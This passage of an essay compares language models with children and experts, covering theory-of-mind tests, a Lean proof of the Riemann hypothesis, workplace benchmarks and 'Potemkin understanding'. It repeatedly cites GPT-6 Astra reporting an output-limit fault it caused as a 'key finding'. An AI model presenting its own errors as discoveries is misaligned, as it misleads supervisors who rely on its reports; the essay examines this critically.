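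The instructions for children and models must also match. Psychologists usually show children pictures and tell the story one step at a time, while most tests of models present it all at once as text. In trials before the main study, Tan and colleagues found that one small model's score on theory of mind ranged from 40.5% to 59.5% depending on how the prompt was worded. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised another model's mathematics score from 29.6% to 57.0% but lowered its vocabulary score from 71.8% to 48.2%. If researchers pick the best prompt for the model, they should put as much effort into finding the best way to ask the child. Either both or neither should get practice questions.

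A child or a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs. A child may be bored or may have forgotten where the biscuit was. Some of the smallest models in *LEVANTE-bench* couldn't write their answers in the required format, so the researchers let them reply with a single letter. Asking where the biscuit is now, and where Maya first put it, shows whether the child or the model followed the story.

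These precautions improve construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. They don't make the total score equivalent to an age. In *LEVANTE-bench*, theory-of-mind questions about facts, emotions and false beliefs differed in difficulty for children, while models did about equally well on all three. Children who have learned that people can be wrong also use this outside the test, for example to keep a secret or to hide a biscuit from a brother. A model might answer every test question correctly and still tell the guest of honour about a surprise party, so a fair comparison would also test for such mistakes.

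## Comparisons with adults and experts

People usually compare models with adults by qualification instead of age. When they say that a model is "at PhD level" or could pass the bar exam, they mean more than that it answered the questions. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably also interview a client, notice that a page is missing from a contract and ask for help when a case is too hard. A model that passes might not be able to do these things. The latest results give us reason to check, because models can now do tasks that experts had tried and failed to do, but they still get wrong work that employees do every week.

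### What models can do now

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, would limit how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, released a proof. Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge found the proof working with Claude and published it without a paper. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

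The proof is correct, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how it was checked. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the library of mathematics that the proof builds on. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists results for all 175,187 of the proof's modules, with no rejections.

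These checks are relevant to Emily Bender's argument that a chatbot's output makes sense only because its readers make sense of it. A proof checker accepts the steps its rules allow and rejects all others, so this proof's validity doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation. The checks don't show whether Claude's words refer to anything, or how Claude found the proof.

Mathematicians posed the problem, built Mathlib and vetted the statement. Alpöge guided the approach, although he says, in an account that Zvi Mowshowitz published that month, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The result was therefore joint work, and we can't tell from it what Alpöge or Claude would have managed alone. But generations of experts had tried the problem without success, so Claude did more than repeat what they knew.

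In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. People wrote the questions, with answers that a computer can check, so the model didn't have to find problems worth solving.

Results on ordinary work are much weaker. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They marked the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models,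 including the newer versions of both, met the employee standard.

Results on freelance projects are similar. The Remote Labor Index covers jobs such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in nine months. Another test, AA-Briefcase, sets projects that would take weeks, with the relevant facts spread among thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that no model met even half of the criteria on 31 of the test's 91 tasks.

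| Test | Best result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | 16.1% of projects (Fable 5) | work at least as good as a paid professional's |
| AA-Briefcase | 3% of tasks (Fable 5) | meeting every criterion |
| Epoch's own tasks, October 2026 | 65% of criteria (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | meeting each criterion for an employee's work |

A model can meet 65% of the criteria on average but meet every criterion on only 3% of tasks. For example, if a task has eight criteria and the model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it meets all eight about 3% of the time (0.65⁸ ≈ 0.03). Real criteria aren't independent, but a large gap can still occur. To compare the 3% with expert performance, we would also need to know how often experts meet every criterion.

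Epoch's average also leaves out making basic charts. Hong and colleagues removed this task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks once models can do them, scores on the remaining tasks will understate progress.

### Work that a computer can check

Models did better on Epoch's clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. When Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked it for a graphic, it included too much information, whereas an Epoch designer drew a simple chart. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks.

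One likely reason is that, during training, a computer can run a program or check a proof millions of times and reward each success with little effort. It can't check as reliably whether a chart is cluttered. Automatic checks also help while the model is working. Lean, a proof checker, rejects a faulty step at once, while a bad research plan may look fine for weeks.

The contrast between well-defined and open-ended tasks isn't absolute. Much of the freelance work in the Remote Labor Index is open-ended, and success there rose more than sixfold. A model can also fail at a well-defined task if it has to notice for itself that something has gone wrong. In a pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

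Employees also learn on the job. This ability to improve is part of an expert's skill, but a test of a single task, taken once, does not measure it. Someone whose chart was too cluttered on Monday can do better on Friday. To test whether models improve in this way, Epoch AI had them play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that they learned from the experience.

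### Why an exam score does not carry over

Exams for adults, like tests for children, are informative because the abilities they measure go together with others they don't. Suppose that 90 out of 100 students who pass a pharmacology exam can spot a dangerous combination of drugs in a patient's notes, but only 30 out of 100 who fail can. A hospital then has good reason to expect this skill from someone who passed, even though the exam didn't test it. But the figure of 90 depends on how people learn pharmacology, and someone who learned it in a very different way could pass the exam and still miss the dangerous combination.

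We would have to show separately that this correlation holds for a model, because new questions and matched conditions don't guarantee that a test measures the skill it is meant to measure. Testing the skill directly is often better, and it is easier with a model than with a person because a model can read a thousand patients' notes in an afternoon.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put the argument in mathematical terms. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and they call the correct interpretation f\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. Keystones can be found because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways.

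Take the haiku, a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. This table shows the correct interpretation, two mistakes a person might make, and one that perhaps only a model would make:

| | "The rule is 5-7-5" | A 5-7-5 poem is a haiku | A 5-8-5 poem is a haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | no |
| Person who thinks the rule is 5-8-5 | no | no | yes |
| Person who thinks any three lines will do | no | yes | yes |
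| Hypothetical model | yes | yes | yes |

The question about the rule is enough to test a person's understanding, because everyone who answers it correctly also answers the other questions correctly. The model answers it correctly too, but accepts a poem that breaks the rule. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the false-fronted villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

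They conclude that exams designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. That condition is stronger than necessary. A model might wrongly require every haiku to mention a frog, a mistake people are unlikely to make, but asking it for the rule would expose the error. An exam is valid for models if any misunderstanding a model could have would make it fail. We can check this only by testing models on much more than the exam.

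### How often models misapply what they can define

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then recognized that it didn't.

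The models failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example of the concept, or edit one so that it did or didn't fit. When they had to judge whether an example fit, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The published rate for this task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

The study has no comparable rate for people. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that the tasks were simply hard by giving examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for those examples but not for the average rate. In the tasks on psychological biases, the models had to classify replies from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A student who can define the sunk cost fallacy might easily fail to spot it in those replies. Teachers include problems in exams because people can recite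 definitions they can't apply.

The researchers partly address this by requiring a correct definition and correct answers to several practical questions. Models that passed this harder test did only modestly better on further questions. This is better evidence of a gap than the definitions alone, but it doesn't show that people would do better on the same questions.

A wrong answer might also come from a consistent but unusual idea of the concept. To test this, the researchers had each model produce an example, then asked it separately whether the example was genuine. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and OpenAI's o3-mini in under 2%. The published scores, 0.64 and 0.03, are again double these rates. A model with a consistent idea of a concept should rarely contradict itself, so an unusual idea alone doesn't explain GPT-4o's errors.

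In a further test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and marked their own answers. The marks were not as expected about 31% of the time on average, and 33% of the time for o3-mini, which had been very consistent earlier. Mancoridis and colleagues describe this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because either the answer or the mark must be wrong. But either error could be a slip. In one example, Claude asked how two people are related if their great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then did not agree with its own answer. A person who loses count of the generations when checking an answer may still know what a third cousin is.

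All these models have since had several successors, so the rates are weak evidence about Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. But the pattern can still occur. GPT-6 Astra reported the effect of its own text limit as a discovery, although it could surely have explained the difference between a discovery and an equipment fault. One such case shows that the gap hasn't closed completely, but it isn't enough to estimate the gap's size.

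### Whether human-level intelligence has arrived

In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes and call the evidence clear. How clear the evidence is depends on what we require for human-level intelligence.

One can make a good case for their answer by requiring of a system only what we require of individual people. Nobody speaks every language, and few surgeons are also number theorists. We don't call people unintelligent because they misremember a date or fall for an optical illusion. By this standard, a system that can translate, write programs, explain the law and help prove the Riemann hypothesis has more than enough breadth and depth.

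Several common objections to the idea that language models understand are much weaker when models are compared with adults and experts. A model needs far more text than a child, but someone who took twenty years to learn French may speak it as well as someone who took two. A model has no body, but a paralysed person can still be a brilliant physicist. Models work differently from brains, but that matters only if intelligence requires humanlike internal workings. These are good replies about ability, but they don't answer the view that understanding requires felt experience, since a system could have all the relevant abilities and feel nothing.

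Language models' record on real work is a harder objection to answer. An ordinary adult with a few months' training can usually do some job, including the parts that aren't in the job description. Someone who counts this ability as part of human-level intelligence can accept all of the models' results in mathematics and still deny that they have reached that level.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets a standard between the two. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. Mollick concludes that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this standard, but still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. Mollick and the *Nature* commentary could agree about everything current models can do and still disagree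 about whether to call it human-level.

### Against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think it is a mistake to search for the right threshold, because there is no single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. One formula might give a system a general intelligence score of 3.56, and an equally plausible formula might give it a very different score.

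Epoch's Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one number. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. A mathematician and a programmer could reasonably disagree about which model is more capable, and averaging their answers wouldn't show that one of them was wrong.

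People's abilities also vary, but in ways we are used to, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call familiar intelligence. They expect AI to have strange intelligence, which combines superhuman skill at some things with failures at others that look easy to us, sometimes within one subject. IQ scores may correlate with wider abilities in people, but that is a correlation within one species, so a model's high score doesn't establish that it has those abilities.

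They apply the same reasoning to failures. Researchers can make a program misclassify a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues called such programs a Potemkin village, a decade before Mancoridis and colleagues took up the comparison. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. The programs made these mistakes because they classified pictures differently from people, in a way that otherwise worked well. That explanation fits GPT-4o less well than it fits a program whose errors are consistent, because GPT-4o contradicted itself about its own examples.

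Some systems can still be ranked without a single scale. If one system does at least as well as another at every task, it ranks at least as high however we weight the tasks. A new version of a model may come close to matching or beating the old one at everything. Models and people can't be ranked this way, since GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that nearly all of Epoch's staff couldn't, but it can't run a pilot experiment as they can.

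A model's abilities may also be correlated. An index like Epoch's is informative only to the extent that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But the two models at the top of that index failed Epoch's employee standard, so even if benchmark scores are correlated, high scores don't guarantee success at work.

Melanie Mitchell, whose 2022 account of human understanding stressed mental models and causes, calls AI an "alien intelligence" in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) and argues that we lack adequate ways to measure it. She recommends borrowing from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they can't assume that a correct response has the same cause as an adult's. Their standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans was responding to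 the questioner's unconscious movements, and failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

Others have tried to avoid human tests. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London describes a test of how well models find the rule behind a sequence and predict what follows. Some newer models did worse than older ones, and all the models struggled as the problems became more complex. Zenil concluded that models patch together things they have seen and can do nothing new when those run out. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis five months later. But Zenil also says that systems with logical tools attached are no longer just language models, so the conclusion may apply only to models without such tools.

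### What happened to the lists of failures

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of sentences that GPT-2 had completed badly. In one, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 gave the new number of frogs as "seventeen". In another, it completed a sentence about where clothes left at the dry cleaner's are with "at my mom's house". Marcus took such mistakes as evidence that a system trained to predict text doesn't understand what it reads, and that more text would not solve the problem.

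The blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2022 that newer models already got many of Marcus's examples right, and bet that larger ones would get most of the rest. Marcus answered that new models still made mistakes of the same general kind, and that correcting particular examples was not the same as understanding.

Alexander was right about the examples. No leading model has trouble with frogs on a log today. This refutes the claim that systems built on next-token prediction can't get such questions right. It doesn't show that making GPT-2 bigger would have been enough, because developers also trained later models on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers, let them work through a problem before replying, and gave them tools.

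A failure shows that a system doesn't reliably do a certain task under certain conditions. Before concluding that it lacks understanding, we have to rule out other explanations, as we do with people. Many university students, told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, say the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents. The students get similar sums right and see the mistake when someone points it out, so we conclude that they answered too quickly, not that they don't understand subtraction. GPT-2's mistakes with small numbers were better evidence against understanding, because it made them often and had no way to correct them.

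It is also ambiguous when a model stops failing on a famous example, because it may have memorized the example, as it may have memorized published stories about false beliefs. Suppose a model that has learned to add and subtract would correctly answer 90% of frog puzzles, old or new, while one that has memorized the published puzzles would correctly answer 90% of those but only 30% of new ones. A right answer to a published puzzle doesn't help us tell which kind of model we have. A right answer to a new puzzle is three times as likely if the model has learned to add and subtract, and five in a row are 3⁵ = 243 times as likely, if the puzzles are independent.

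The kinds of failure have changed as well. Mollick writes that the gaps in Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. The Decoder reports that weaker models have trouble with basic execution in long projects and that the types of error shift as models improve. Any reader could see that GPT-2's answer about the frogs was wrong, but a reader had to know how the experiment worked to see what was wrong with GPT-6 Astra's "key finding". New failures will therefore take more expertise to find, and a shorter list of them could mean either that models make fewer mistakes or that we notice fewer.

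### Comparisons that hold up

Some comparisons between models and experts are based on a job, such as that of a research assistant who plans a small experiment, runs it and reports the result. These comparisons don't depend on a single scale or on what a score implies about people.

We can compare models and human assistants by having each carry out the same 20 experiments with the same tools and instructions. Researchers who didn't know whether a model or a person had done each one would decide how many to accept. If they accepted 15 from a model and 15 from a person, the two would be equally good at this job under these conditions. That result wouldn't show that the model was as good as the person at supervising students.

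The types of error could still differ. The person's five rejected reports might have missing labels and arithmetic errors, while the model's five might present equipment faults as discoveries. False discoveries are worse for a supervisor because they are harder to spot than missing labels and may be published. So two assistants with the same score may need very different amounts of checking.

Testing an assistant on new cases shows how far its ability extends. An assistant that has learned to look out for limits on text length might still miss a questionnaire that cuts off long replies, or a thermometer that stops at 40 degrees. All three lose part of the data, and someone who understands the problem should recognize it in each. Testers should also give the assistant feedback and test it again a week later, since we expect a human assistant to remember what they learned about the thermometer.

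We can also compare mechanisms. A model that reports a false discovery may never have represented that the runs were cut short, or it may have represented this but not used it to reach its conclusion. Researchers could look for the information with a probe, then strengthen it and see whether the report changes. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute, as it often is with people, because the explanation may not match what caused the answer. Outside researchers can run such experiments on models whose weights are public, but they need the developer's permission for the strongest models.
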